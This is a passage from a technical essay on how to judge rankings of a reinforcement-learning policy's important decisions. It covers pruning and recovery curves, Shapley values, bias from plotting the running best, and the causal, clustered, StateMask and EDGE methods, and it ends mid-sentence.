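| A only | Goes to B and takes the default there | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| B only | Takes the default at A and exits | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| A and B | Goes to B and takes the policy's action there | 0 | 10 |

Ranking A first produces the curve 4, 0, 10, because restoring the original policy's decision at A loses all the reward the default was earning. Ranking B first produces 4, 4, 10. The original decision at B would give 10 points to any agent that reached B, but no agent does, so restoring it leaves the reward at 4.

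The curve depends on the default as well as the policy. Suppose the default at B earned 8 instead of 0, with everything else unchanged. Restoring A first would then give 4, 8, 10, and restoring B first would still give 4, 4, 10, so the better order switches even though the policy has not changed.

### When restoring a decision helps

The policy's action at A is right for an agent that will also act well at B, but it is a mistake for the pruned policy with only A restored. The general rule is the policy improvement theorem, given in the *Dynamic Programming* chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook. It covers changing any policy's action in one state. If taking the new action and then following the old policy has a higher expected return from that state than following the old policy throughout, the changed policy is better in that state and no worse in any other.

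In the pruning test, the policy under improvement is the pruned one. Restoring state s therefore helps if

$$Q^{\pi_K}(s, \pi(s)) > V^{\pi_K}(s)$$

The superscripts matter because training made π(s) a good action when π also makes the later choices, while the condition requires it to be a good action when $\pi_K$ makes them. With nothing restored, the policy's action at A leads to B, where the default action earns 0. Exiting earns 4, so the condition fails. Once the policy's action at B is restored, its action at A leads to 10 instead, and the condition holds. Meeting the condition at a state raises the average score only if the agent sometimes reaches that state. Restoring B first left the curve flat because the agent never reached B.

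The theorem and the lemma together imply that whenever the original policy earns more than the pruned one, the experimenter can restore at least one more state without lowering the reward. With the pruned policy as the baseline, the lemma shows that the gap J(π) − J(π_K) is the sum, over the original policy's runs, of the gains from using π(s) in place of the default in each unrestored state. If the gap is positive, at least one of those gains must be positive, and by the theorem restoring that state does not lower the reward. With nothing restored in the example, the gains along the original route are −4 at A and +10 at B, which add up to the gap of 6, and B is the safe state to restore.

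The states can therefore be restored in an order that never lowers the reward before it reaches its original level. If a curve falls before reaching that level, by more than noise can explain, a different order would have avoided the fall. This argument requires that the default depend only on the present state and that the experimenter restore states one at a time. Restoring an abstract state changes the decisions in many real states at once, and the harm in some may outweigh the gain in others. The default "repeat the previous action" causes a similar problem, because a restored action can be repeated in the states that follow.

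An order whose curve never falls isn't necessarily the best one, and there may be no order that is best at every point. Suppose the default at A in the example leads to a third state, C, instead of ending the episode. At C, the policy's action earns 4 and the default earns 0. If the experimenter may restore only one state, the best choice is C, which earns 4, because A or B alone earns nothing. If the experimenter may restore two, the best choice is A and B, which earn 10. No ranking is best at both points, because a ranking that starts with C can't have A and B as its first two states.

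The original policy always goes from A to B and never visits C, so C is an off-distribution state. A pruned policy with only C restored still keeps 40% of the reward, which the agent earns by a route the original policy never takes.

### Averaging over every order

Since the effect of restoring a state depends on what came before it, one remedy is to average over all the possible orders. This average is the Shapley value. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) traces it to work by Shapley in 1953 on cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff and the problem is to decide how much of it each one contributed. For a restored state s among n ranked states, it is

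$$\phi_s = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[J(\pi_{P \cup \{s\}}) - J(\pi_P)\right]$$

where P is the set of states that come before s in the order.

The two-state example has two orders. A changes the reward by −4 if it comes first and by +6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. B changes the reward by 0 if it comes first and by +10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5. The two values add up to 6, the difference between the original reward of 10 and the 4 that the default earns alone. Shapley values always sum to this difference because the changes within each order do. If the default at B were worth 8 instead of 0, A's value would be 5 and B's would be 1.

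On the nine-decision route, the agent needs three particular decisions to reach the goal. Each has a Shapley value of about 0.325, a third of the reward. The other six have a value of zero if an undefined first move counts as failure.

A decision's Shapley value equals the average effect of keeping it in mutant runs, taken over all mutation rates from 0 to 1. In the two-state example with mutation rate μ, an agent that follows the policy at A earns 10(1 − μ) on average, because it then needs B to be unmutated, and an agent that takes the default at A earns 4. Keeping the decision at A therefore adds 6 − 10μ to the average reward. That would be 4 points at the rate of 0.2 used for MiniGrid and the Atari games and 2 points at CartPole's rate of 0.4, while above 0.6 keeping the decision would lower the reward. The average of 6 − 10μ over all rates is 1, which is A's Shapley value. Keeping the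 decision at B adds 10(1 − μ), counting the runs that never reach B, and this averages to B's Shapley value of 5. A test suite with a single mutation rate samples the effect at only that rate.

Explanations of reinforcement learning that use Shapley values mostly treat the features of a state as the players. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a feature's contribution as the change in a value when the feature joins a group of others, averaged over the possible groups. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) includes an example from a game of re-rolling dice. When the dice show 3 and 6, the 6 contributes positively to the estimated return and the 3 negatively. Those values explain a choice or a prediction in one state, whereas the values for A and B divide the reward of a whole run among decisions in different states.

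Exact Shapley values need the same impractical number of combinations as an exact ranking. Sampling random orders reduces that number, but with 50 states, 1,000 sampled orders and 50 episodes for each pruned policy, an experimenter would still need about 2.5 million episodes.

A Shapley value is also an average over many different pruned policies, most of which nobody would use. In the three-state example, the values are 3 for A, 5 for B and 2 for C, so C gets a fifth of the credit for the reward even though the original policy never visits it. C may matter to someone who wants to know how the policy handles the aftermath of an unexpected action, but it is irrelevant to how the policy normally earns its reward.

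### How Pouget and colleagues drew their curves

Pouget and colleagues state in an appendix that pruned policies do not improve monotonically as states are restored. They explain that, as in the example, restoring a state can send the agent down a new path where it still takes the default action in other states, and it may then fail.

Their graphs nevertheless never fall, because each point shows the highest reward reached with at most that percentage of states restored. They treat the share of steps in the same way. They justify this with a case in which one pruned policy recovers 60% of the reward with 35% of states restored, and another recovers 70% with 30%. The second policy recovers more reward with fewer restored states, so they report 70% at both 30% and 35%.

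Plotting the running best is reasonable if the aim is to find a small policy that works well. But the test is also supposed to judge the ranking, and the fall from 70% to 60% is evidence about the ranking. In the two-state example, the running best turns 4, 0, 10 into 4, 4, 10, which is identical to the curve for the other order, even though only one of the two rankings put first a decision that was harmful by itself.

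Using the running best affects the thresholds in their tables less, because a raw curve and its running best first reach 90% at the same point. However, the raw curve may later drop below 90%, which the running best would not show.

The fault-localisation curves involve a second maximum. Pouget and colleagues computed four rankings, one for each scoring formula, and plotted the best of the four results at each point, reasoning that they were free to use any of the formulas. The plotted curve can therefore follow Ochiai at 10% of states and Wong-II at 20%, so that no single ranking produced it. A reader who wanted the top fifth of the policy's decisions would first have to know which formula gave the best result at that point. The two baselines, random order and visit frequency, had no such choice of formulas. Pouget and colleagues provide separate graphs for each measure on the project's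 website.

### Why the best of several noisy averages is too high

Each point on a curve is an average over a limited number of episodes, 50 for each Atari game, so it depends partly on chance. The highest of several points is likely to be one that chance raised, so it tends to overstate its policy's true reward, even though each point on its own is an unbiased estimate.

Plotting the best average found so far can make a flat curve appear to rise substantially. Suppose that four formulas are used to rank decisions, and that every pruned policy on a ten-point curve truly retains 50% of the reward under each formula. If the reward from single episodes varies with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 5.7 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of the four averages at the first point will be about 56%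 in a typical experiment. By the tenth point, the running best is the largest of 40 averages and will be about 62%.

The same luck affects where the measured curve reaches a threshold. With these figures, a pruned policy that truly retains 85% of the reward has about a 19% chance of averaging 90% or more over 50 episodes. If four such policies are tested, the chance that at least one averages 90% or more is about 57%.

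The bias shrinks when episodes vary less, and it vanishes when every run earns the same reward, as with a CartPole policy that always keeps the pole up for the full 200 steps. The bias is worst in games where the trained policy is only slightly better than random play, because the adjusted ratio then magnifies every error. In Demon Attack, the trained policy averages 133.5 points and random play averages 91, so an error of 5 points in a pruned policy's average changes retained reward by 12 percentage points. In Ice Hockey, the gap is 2.2 goals, so one extra goal per game adds 45 percentage points.

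Repeating the whole experiment and reporting the spread doesn't remove the bias, because each repetition takes maxima in the same way. The experimenter can remove it by picking the best of the four rankings on one batch of episodes and then running that pruned policy on new episodes. The new average is a fair estimate of that policy's expected reward. Having four formulas may still give some advantage, since one may really be better than the rest. A fair comparison would also use the best of four random orders as the random baseline.

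### States that no ranking covers

States that never came up in the mutant runs stay on the default along the whole curve. In the lemma's terms, they are always outside K, so they contribute to the loss even at 100% on the horizontal axis.

Boxing is their most extreme case. With every ranked state restored, the pruned policy recovered only 30% of the original reward, because 75% of the states it visited had never appeared during the ranking. Any order of the ranked states would have ended at the same 30%, so the low maximum reflects how few states the mutant runs covered and is not evidence that the order was bad.

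They suggest three remedies: run the ranking procedure for longer, use a coarser abstraction, or let the original policy act in unranked states. The last is the simplest and guarantees that the curve ends at 100%, but it also changes where the curve starts. Even with no ranked state restored, the agent would follow the original policy in every unranked state, so a method that ranked hardly anything would appear to recover most of the reward at once. Whether or not the original policy acts in unranked states, the share of steps the agent spends in them would show how much of the result the ranking could have influenced.

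### Two later reports of steady improvement

Two later papers use the same test with different rankings. McNamee and Chockler, who ranked decisions by estimated causal effect, write that performance "monotonically approaches" that of the original policy as more of the top-ranked decisions are restored. Levin and Chockler, who ranked clusters of states, use almost the same words. Neither paper mentions the falls that Pouget and colleagues describe or states whether its curves show the running best.

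If they do, the steady rise comes from the plotting and would appear for any ranking, including a random one. If they show raw averages, the rise is a real finding, and a surprising one, because both papers use some of the same tasks and have Pouget and colleagues' fault-localisation method as a baseline.

Averaging may also hide drops in individual curves, since McNamee and Chockler plot the mean over 20 experimental runs, with its standard error. For example, a curve of 4, 0, 10 and another of 0, 8, 10 average to 2, 4, 10, which rises at every step even though the first curve drops.

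### Reading a curve

A steep early rise is good evidence that the top-ranked states, together with that default, are enough to earn most of the reward. It does not show that each of those states is necessary or that they are in the right order. Only a comparison with other rankings can show whether other sets of the same size would fail. The rise can also be too steep for the measurements to resolve. In Pouget and colleagues' tables, the Breakout curve reaches both 50% and 90% of the reward at 10% of states, or at 40% with the hand-made abstraction. In each case the curve jumps from below half the reward to at least nine tenths between consecutive measured points. The necessary decisions are somewhere in the group restored at the second point, but the curve does not show which ones they are.

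Flat stretches have several possible causes. The default may do as well as the policy in the newly restored states, which would make them unimportant under that default. The agent may never reach those states, as with B in the example, which can be checked by counting visits to them. The states may be useful only together with others further down the ranking. If the graph shows the running best, a flat stretch may also hide a drop, which would be visible in the raw scores.

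A curve that rises late is the hardest to interpret. The important decisions may be ranked near the bottom, or the task may need a good decision almost everywhere, so that the curve rises late for every order. If the curves for many random orders rise just as late, the second explanation becomes more likely, though an untried order could still place a small sufficient set of decisions first. A curve can also rise late when plotted against the share of states but early when plotted against the share of steps, as in Krull, if many decisions are necessary but seldom come up.

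When a raw curve falls by more than chance would explain, the ranking has placed a decision ahead of the others that make it useful. Under the conditions given earlier, another order would have avoided the fall. That decision may still be important, as A is in the example, where it is essential to earning the full 10 points. If the original policy is imperfect, a fall near the right-hand end may mean that the default was better in the states restored there and the pruned policy had been outperforming the original.

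### What to report

The graph should show the raw average reward of every pruned policy, with a separate curve for each ranking. A second line can show the running best for readers who want the smallest policy that works. The same data should be plotted against both the share of states restored and the share of steps on which the original policy acts. In the two-state example, restoring B restores half the states, but the original policy acts on none of the steps. A reader who saw only the share of states would think that half the policy was back in use. On the steps axis, lines should join the points in the order the experimenter restored the states, even if the line doubles back.

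Every curve should include its starting score, the reward with no states restored. In the example, the default alone keeps 40% of the reward, so a pruned policy that also keeps 40% has gained nothing from its restored states. The adjusted ratio can replace the starting score only if the default action is random. The score with every ranked state restored is equally useful, because every ranking of those states ends at that score.

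Intervals should account for random variation in both the evaluation episodes and the ranking, which comes from a random set of mutant runs. Measuring the variation in the ranking requires computing it from scratch several times. For the evaluation alone, 50 episodes with the spread assumed above give a 95% interval of about ±11 percentage points, and narrowing it to ±3 would take about 680 episodes. At 600 steps each, that is roughly 410,000 steps for one point on one curve, which is practical for a few important points, such as the one where the curve crosses 90%.

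Those episodes should be new ones, not those used to build the ranking, choose among formulas or pick the best point. This matters especially for Levin and Chockler's method, which ranks each cluster by the reward a pruned policy earns with only that cluster restored. The top cluster's average reward in those runs is likely to be somewhat inflated by chance, and reusing it as the first point on the curve would carry over the same error.

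## Later experiments with causal and clustered rankings

Researchers have also used the pruning test to compare fault localisation with McNamee and Chockler's causal ranking and Levin and Chockler's clustered rankings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of these rankings come from measurements that closely resemble the test.

### The causal effect of one decision

McNamee and Chockler start from an account of causation that they trace to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. One event causes another if it comes first and the second would not have happened without it. Here the first event is the policy's decision in some state, and the second is success in earning the reward. They measure the effect as a difference in expected return:

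$$C(s_t,a_t) = V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \text{random}}\left[V_{\pi,a'}(s_0)\right]$$

$V_{\pi,a}(s_0)$ is the expected return from the starting state if the agent takes action a at time t and follows π at every other step. The first term uses the policy's own action, and the second averages over random actions. The score is therefore the expected loss of reward if only the action at time t were random.

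This avoids two weaknesses of the fault-localisation scores. It uses the reward itself, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a pass condition. It also gives a score of zero to any decision that makes no difference, such as the one beside the goal in the earlier example.

McNamee and Chockler tested the causal ranking on twenty MiniGrid environments in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into lava. Their pruned policies acted at random outside the restored states. The causal ranking recovered reward about as well as fault localisation did. They call the work preliminary and acknowledge that it did not improve performance overall.

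### One replacement against many

The formula replaces one action and lets the original policy choose all the others, whereas a heavily pruned policy replaces most of them at once. The reward lost to pruning also depends on the states the pruned policy visits, but the score is based on those the original policy visits.

A pruned policy may visit the same states many times, so small losses can add up. Suppose the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and an episode lasts at most 322 steps, as in the earlier MiniGrid task. In open space, a random action is wrong two times in three, and a wrong turn wastes two steps, so the expected loss is about 0.004. When the agent faces lava and ought to turn, a random action kills it one time in three, so the expected loss is about 0.32. The causal ranking correctly puts the lava states first. But a pruned policy that acts at random in open space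 may wander until it runs out of steps, so the states that scored 0.004 each can together determine whether it gets any reward.

The score can also be zero for an important decision that has a backup. Suppose a fixed route passes a coin worth 10 points twice. The policy takes the coin on the first pass, or on the second if it missed the first time, and later takes another coin worth 1 point. The replacement action never takes a coin. Replacing only the first attempt at the large coin loses no points because the second succeeds, and replacing only the second loses none because the agent already has the coin. Both attempts score zero, so the decision to take the small coin ranks first. Restoring that decision alone recovers 1 of the 11 points, while restoring either attempt at the large coin would recover 10.

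The mismatch may have been smaller in the experiment than in the formula. McNamee and Chockler say their procedure is similar to the one for fault localisation, which suggests that they estimated the effects from mutant runs. If so, other decisions in those runs also used the default, and the estimates would partly reflect how decisions work together. The paper does not give enough detail to settle this. It proposes methods that account for combinations of actions as future work.

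Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define "true criticality" as the expected discounted reward lost when the agent takes n random actions in a row, starting at time t, and then returns to its policy. With n = 1, this is close to the causal effect. If n is large enough to cover both passes of the coin, the measure captures the loss. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with n, so Grushin and colleagues estimate the average by replaying the episode from the same moment with different random actions. The measure is only a partial solution because it covers consecutive steps, whereas pruning removes decisions scattered over the whole run.

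### What a tie in retained reward can support

McNamee and Chockler argue that, despite the tie, the causal ranking is "more direct and interpretable". The argument that it is more direct is good. A causal effect of 0.3 means an expected loss of 0.3 reward from one random action, while an Ochiai score of 0.85 has no such meaning. But this follows from the formulas, so it would be equally true if the causal ranking had done worse in the experiment.

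The tie could show that using the clearer score doesn't reduce performance, but only if the experiment was precise enough to detect a difference that matters. The paper doesn't report how large a gap the experiment could have ruled out. An average over twenty environments can also hide large differences in each direction. However, if the fault-localisation curve again used the best of several formulas at each point, a tie would be a slightly better result for the causal ranking than it appears.

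McNamee and Chockler do not report how much the two rankings overlap, which would help in interpreting the tie. If both put mostly the same states at the top, a tie is expected, and it is reasonable to choose the score with the clearer meaning. If they put different states at the top, two conflicting explanations of the policy retained equal reward, and the test gives no reason to believe one over the other.

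Whether people find the causal ranking easier to interpret is a separate matter that no recovery curve addresses.

### Looking for groups of states

Levin and Chockler object to scoring states one at a time, whether by fault localisation or by causal effect. They theorise that no single state can be especially important, particularly in complex environments, and that actions in different states often have a large effect only in combination.

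This is more plausible for restoring decisions than for removing them. On the nine-decision route described earlier, restoring only one of the three necessary decisions earns no reward, as their argument implies. But removing any one of them from the full policy loses the whole reward, so in that sense each is very important by itself.

Their method looks for both kinds of importance with two suites of mutant runs. The default is to repeat the previous action. The random assignment of states to the policy or the default now lasts for several episodes, and the method records their average reward. The suites differ in the mutation rate μ:

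- The "+" suite has μ above 0.5, so most states are on the default. From the successful runs, the method records the set of states where the policy still acted. These are small sets that were enough to earn the reward.
- The "−" suite uses the rate 1 − μ, so most states keep the policy's action. From the unsuccessful runs, the method records the set of states on the default. These are small sets whose removal did serious harm.

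With μ at 0.8, the policy chooses the action in about a fifth of the states visited in the "+" runs. These runs are therefore much closer to the left-hand end of a recovery curve than the mutant runs used for fault localisation or runs with a single replacement.

### From recorded sets to clusters

A recorded set contains many states that were there by chance. To find the ones that matter together, Levin and Chockler borrow a technique from text search called TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives a word a high weight in a document if the word is common there but rare in the rest of the collection. Here each recorded set D is a document, each state t is a word and each suite C is a collection. The weight of a state in a set is the product of two factors:

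$$\mathrm{TF}(D,t) = D(t)\left(R(D)^2 - T(C)\right), \qquad \mathrm{IDF}(t) = \frac{1}{\log_\delta\left(C(t)+\delta\right)}$$

D(t) is 1 if the set contains the state and 0 otherwise. R(D) is the set's average reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its suite. T(C) is 0 for the "+" suite and 1 for the "−" suite, so sets that earned a lot get large positive weights and sets whose removal hurt get large negative ones. (The first version of the paper, from 2023, has a different TF formula, in which the weight doesn't depend on whether the set contains the state.)

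The squaring is meant to separate high-reward sets from low-reward ones. It does this in the "+" suite, where rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 give weights of 0.81 and 0.36. In the "−" suite, however, it brings the weights of the most harmful removals closer together, so rewards of 0.1 and 0.4 give −0.99 and −0.84.

The second factor reduces the weight of common states, but more gently than in text search, where a word that occurs in every document gets a weight of about zero. C(t) is the number of sets that contain the state. When the setting δ is 10, a state in 90 sets gets a factor of 1/2, and a state in 990 sets gets a factor of 1/3. A smaller δ reduces the weights more.

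Each set is now a list of weights, one per state. Levin and Chockler apply principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the combinations of variables that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Each component gives every state a coefficient. For each of the first few components, they group a fixed share of the states, those with the largest absolute coefficients, into a cluster. Doing this for the "+" sets, the "−" sets and both together produces three rankings, called cluster+, cluster− and cluster+−.

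This step could work against its purpose in two ways. Ignoring the sign of the coefficients puts states with opposite signs in the same cluster, even though they tend to have high weights in different sets. The analysis also relies on variation in the weights, and the weight of a state that every success requires may hardly vary. Suppose that leaving the nine-decision route always means failure. Every successful set in the "+" suite then contains the three necessary decisions and earns the same reward, so the weights of those three never change. A component analysis based on covariances, as the paper describes it, would give them coefficients of zero and build the clusters from the other six. The "−" suite doesn't have this problem, because different failures come from losing different decisions.

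In the last step, the method runs the policy with only one cluster restored and records the average reward. It repeats this for every cluster and ranks the clusters from highest average to lowest.

### Bowling, Krull and the other games

Levin and Chockler compared the three rankings with fault localisation, visit frequency and random order on MiniGrid and several Atari games. They present graphs for Bowling and Krull, the games they found best suited to clustering.

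In Bowling, all three cluster rankings recovered most of the reward with a much smaller share of states than fault localisation did, but visit frequency required an even smaller share. Measured by steps, cluster− performed about as well as visit frequency, reaching 80% of the reward with fewer steps but 95% with more.

The cluster rankings did better in Krull. All three again beat fault localisation by share of states, and cluster+ and cluster+− did about as well as visit frequency. By share of steps, cluster+ beat every other method.

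The other results were mixed. In many Atari games, clustering beat either fault localisation or visit frequency, but not both. With three cluster rankings, the method also had three chances to beat each baseline in every game. The two graphs therefore show clustering under favourable conditions, and the typical result is weaker.

Levin and Chockler infer from the Krull result that the game has a set of states that are neither especially common nor individually important but together restore much of the reward. That would fit the curves, but the curves do not test it directly. One test would be to restore each state in the top cluster alone, then the whole cluster, and check whether the cluster gains much more reward than the sum of the individual gains.

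They advise using a portfolio of methods, because each probably suits different environments. This is sensible for someone who wants the smallest policy that works, since they can try every ranking and keep the best. It is less helpful for someone who wants to understand the policy, because the rankings may disagree about which decisions matter, and choosing the one with the best curve assumes that retained reward identifies the best explanation.

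### When the ranking and the test measure the same thing

The last step of the clustering method makes the start of the test circular. The first pruned policy restores only the top cluster, which repeats the measurement that ranked that cluster first. Unless estimation errors affected the ranking, no other order of those clusters could give a higher true reward at that point.

Running new episodes removes the luck in the original averages, but not the advantage of choosing the best of several clusters, because the clusters really do differ. Suppose ten clusters are made by drawing states at random, and such clusters truly retain 20% of the reward on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of the ten would typically retain about 35%. The baseline in the experiment, a random order of states, involves no such selection. Part of the success in Bowling and Krull may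 therefore come from trying out clusters and keeping the best, rather than from the weights or the component analysis. Ranking randomly drawn clusters by the same last step would show how much of the success comes from this selection.

Later points on the curve are less circular because they restore several clusters together, and the method never measured those combinations. The two clusters that do best individually may do badly as a pair, so the ranking can still produce a poor curve.

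The methods behind other rankings resemble the pruning test to different degrees. *RICE* (2024) uses StateMask, a method by Cheng and colleagues (2023) that trains a second neural network to choose the steps at which the agent acts at random. The training minimises the gap between the original policy's reward and the reward with those random actions. The network that produces the ranking is therefore trained on nearly the same quantity that the pruning test measures.

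| Ranking | What determines the order | What is on the default during scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fault localisation | How often mutant runs pass or fail | A minority of the states visited |
| Causal effect, by its formula | Expected reward lost | One action |
| Clusters | Average reward earned | Every state outside one cluster |
| StateMask | A network trained to keep reward unchanged | The steps the network selects |

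The ranking method and the test overlap less for fault localisation. Its mutant runs use the same default action as the pruned policies, but Pouget and colleagues never used a pruned policy's reward to order the states. Their ranking could easily have failed the test, and in some games it did. A good curve is therefore stronger evidence that a general measure of importance has identified useful decisions.

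How much the circularity matters depends on the claim. To show that a small set of decisions is enough to earn most of the reward, it is sound to search for such a set and then confirm its reward on new episodes. But Levin and Chockler also argue that clustering describes the importance of states more accurately than ranking them individually. The top cluster's reward is poor evidence for that, because the method chose the cluster for its reward.

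### What an independent comparison would need

Ideally, researchers would test a ranking against a known right answer, as some software engineering benchmarks allow. Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, tested a causal ranking of program code on 827 real bugs whose locations were known. The ranking put the faulty code first for 103 bugs, compared with 89 for the best existing method. Its mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the faulty code, was 0.349, compared with 0.301.

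The known locations also showed which parts of the method helped. The basic causal score reached 0.269, below the best existing method. The improvement came from adding a penalty for changes that broke working tests and a preference for small changes. Navaratnarajah and colleagues chose one setting because it worked best on the same benchmark, so the margin may be slightly inflated. Even so, the experiment could distinguish between rankings using a measure other than the quantity they were built from.

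Their causal score also handles backups. They note that changing one piece of code rarely reveals a fault, so they consider sets of changes made together. An element's "responsibility" is one divided by the size of the smallest set of changes that contains it, alters the outcome, and has no redundant changes. In the coin example, let the outcome be whether the agent earns at least 10 points. Each attempt at the large coin then has a responsibility of one half, because the agent falls short only if it misses both, and the small coin has a responsibility of zero. This ranks the right decisions first, but finding the smallest sets is impractical for large programs, so Navaratnarajah and colleagues use approximations.

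A trained policy comes with no record of which decisions matter, but an experimenter could build a policy for which this is known. It could take the default action everywhere except in a few chosen states, where a different action is needed to earn the reward. A good ranking would put those states at the top. In a task with 20 states, the experimenter could also compute the expected reward of all 1,048,576 pruned policies and see how close each ranking comes to the best set of each size.

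For larger tasks, researchers could build the ranking with one default action and test it with another, or build it in one group of mazes and test it in new ones where the same states occur. Either test would reveal a ranking that works only under the conditions that produced it, though neither would be fully independent of reward. Every method, including the random baseline, should have the same number of episodes and of variants to choose from. Researchers should also choose the games before seeing the results.

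Another option is to give the ranking a different job. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use a ranking to decide which of a policy's decisions to check for safety. They work with a complete model of the environment and define a state's importance as

$$\mathrm{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'}\left(e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a) - e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a')\right)$$

where $e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a)$ is the highest probability of staying safe that remains possible after taking action a in state s. In a grid world with 196 states, they had to look up only 33 of the policy's decisions to establish from which states it was safe. When they chose decisions at random, they needed almost all of them.

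This importance measure can't be used directly as a standard for judging the other rankings. It initially depends only on the environment, because it is calculated as if the best possible choices will follow. The policy affects it only as the procedure looks up decisions and fixes them in the model. But the fault-localisation, causal and clustered rankings could all be usefully compared by the number of decisions a tester has to check, which involves neither a default action nor retained reward. Pranger and colleagues compared their method only with random choices of what to test.

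## The reverse test: disrupting the decisions ranked most important

The pruning test is a sufficiency test because it shows whether the top-ranked decisions are enough to earn the reward. A necessity test does the reverse. The experimenter finds the most critical time steps, makes the agent act at random there, leaves the rest of the policy unchanged, and measures how far the reward falls. The two tests can give different results for the same decision, so a ranking that does well on one may do badly on the other.

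### How the two tests can disagree

Suppose an agent earns 1 point if it makes at least one of two good decisions, A and B. Its policy makes both, and a random action never succeeds at either.

| Test of A | Action at A | Action at B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A, disrupt B | Policy's | Random | 1 |
| Disrupt A, keep B | Random | Policy's | 1 |

Keeping A alone retains all the reward, which makes A look important, but disrupting A loses none of it, which makes A look irrelevant. If the agent needed both decisions, the results would be reversed, because keeping A alone would earn nothing and disrupting A would lose all the reward.

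A necessity test can detect the redundancy only by disrupting A and B together. If a third decision would also suffice, the experimenter has to disrupt all three.

If a ranking covers every state and both tests use the same default action, disrupting the top 20% of states gives the same policy as restoring the bottom 80%. The necessity results for a ranking are therefore the recovery curve of the reversed ranking, read from right to left. In the example, both possible orders recover all the reward with the first decision, so a steep recovery curve doesn't imply that the reversed ranking has a poor one.

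This equivalence assumes that the default takes over on every visit to a disrupted state. The necessity tests described below disrupt only a few time steps of one run, after which the policy resumes and may repair the damage. Suppose that a wall stands just beyond the corner in the nine-decision route from earlier. If the default permanently replaces the turn, the agent pushes against the wall until the episode ends, but if it does so for only one time step, the agent bumps into the wall once and then turns. The wasted step lowers the reward by only 0.9/322, or about 0.003, which makes an essential decision look unimportant.

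### Disrupting part of a recorded episode

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, introduced a version of the necessity test that later papers adapted:

1. Record an episode, rank its time steps, and select the top K.
2. Find the longest unbroken run of steps among those selected, and call its length l.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
4. Take random actions for l steps.
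5. Let the policy finish the episode, and record the change in final reward, d.

The policy has to play out the rest of the episode because a changed action alters the states that follow. Splicing random actions into a fixed recording would produce an episode that could never happen.

The fidelity score combines the size of the change with the length of the disruption. If the episode has T steps and $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change in reward, Guo and colleagues use

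$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

where lower is better. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, reverse the sign so that higher is better:

$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{T}$$

Either way, the score depends on the change in reward per unit of time disrupted, which can favour a ranking whose top steps are scattered. Suppose an episode has 200 steps and the experimenter selects the top 20. One ranking puts all 20 in a single block, and disrupting the block changes the reward by half the maximum. Its score on the second formula is log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6 with natural logarithms. Another ranking selects ten separate pairs, so the test disrupts only one pair. If that changes the reward by a tenth of the maximum, the score is log(0.1/0.01), or about 2.3. The second ranking scores higher even though the test disrupts only 2 of its top 20 steps.

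Disrupting a single run of steps also misses backups that come at different times, like A and B. Guo and colleagues suggest that a better test would cover several runs.

The score uses the absolute value of d, so gains count as much as losses. That makes sense for explaining a defeat, since the critical step may be one where almost any other action would have won. But it also means that a high score doesn't show that the policy's decision was good.

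Taking the absolute value also makes steps look important when the outcome changed only by chance. Suppose an agent wins half the time from some point on, whatever it does. A replay from that point will end differently from the recording about half the time, even though the disrupted steps were irrelevant. When the ending doesn't change, d is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the score has no finite value for that episode. *RICE* avoids this by averaging the change in reward first.

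Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, use a measure that makes the role of luck easier to see. Their Relative Reward Difference compares the selected steps with randomly chosen ones:

$$\mathrm{RRD} = \frac{|R_{\text{select}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}{|R_{\text{random}} - R_{\text{origin}}|}$$

$R_{\text{origin}}$ is the reward before any disruption, and the other two are the rewards after disrupting the selected steps and the random steps. A ratio near 1 means that the ranking finds important steps no better than chance. The fidelity score has no such reference point, so a score of 1.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what random steps would have scored in the same game.

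### EDGE: reading importance off a reward predictor

EDGE ranks time steps by learning to predict how episodes end. It needs only recorded states, actions and rewards. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, converts each step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, then reduces each step to a single number $f_t$, taking account of similarities between steps and between whole episodes. For a numerical reward, the last stage is a linear regression:

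$$\text{predicted final reward} = \sum_t w_t f_t$$

The importance scores come from the weights $w_t$. In the fidelity experiment, Guo and colleagues used one set of weights for all episodes, so the thirtieth step had the same importance score in every game. They also describe ways to adapt the scores to individual episodes.

EDGE never changes an action while it computes a ranking, so its weights reflect only how strongly each step is associated with the outcome. In a losing game of Pong, it highlighted the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. The miss predicts the defeat very well, but the mistake may have come earlier, when the agent moved out of position. A necessity test is a useful check on such a ranking because it changes the top-ranked actions and measures the effect.

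Guo and colleagues ran the test on Pong and two contests between simulated humanoid robots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker, and Kick-And-Defend is a penalty shootout. The baselines, like EDGE, learned to predict final reward from episodes. Two baselines, an attention network and Rationale Net, had built-in importance weights. Another, Rudder, divided the predicted reward among the steps, and the last applied the best of several gradient-based methods to an ordinary recurrent network. EDGE had the best fidelity in all three games for every choice of K, though the scores appear only in a graph. This supports the design of EDGE over other reward predictors, but the graph has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much better than chance EDGE was.

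### StateMask: trained for sufficiency

StateMask learns by intervening: its second network, the mask network, chooses the steps at which the agent acts at random. Cheng and colleagues freeze the policy and train the mask network to randomise as many steps as possible without changing the expected reward. If $m_t$ is 1 when the mask network randomises step t and 0 otherwise, the problem is

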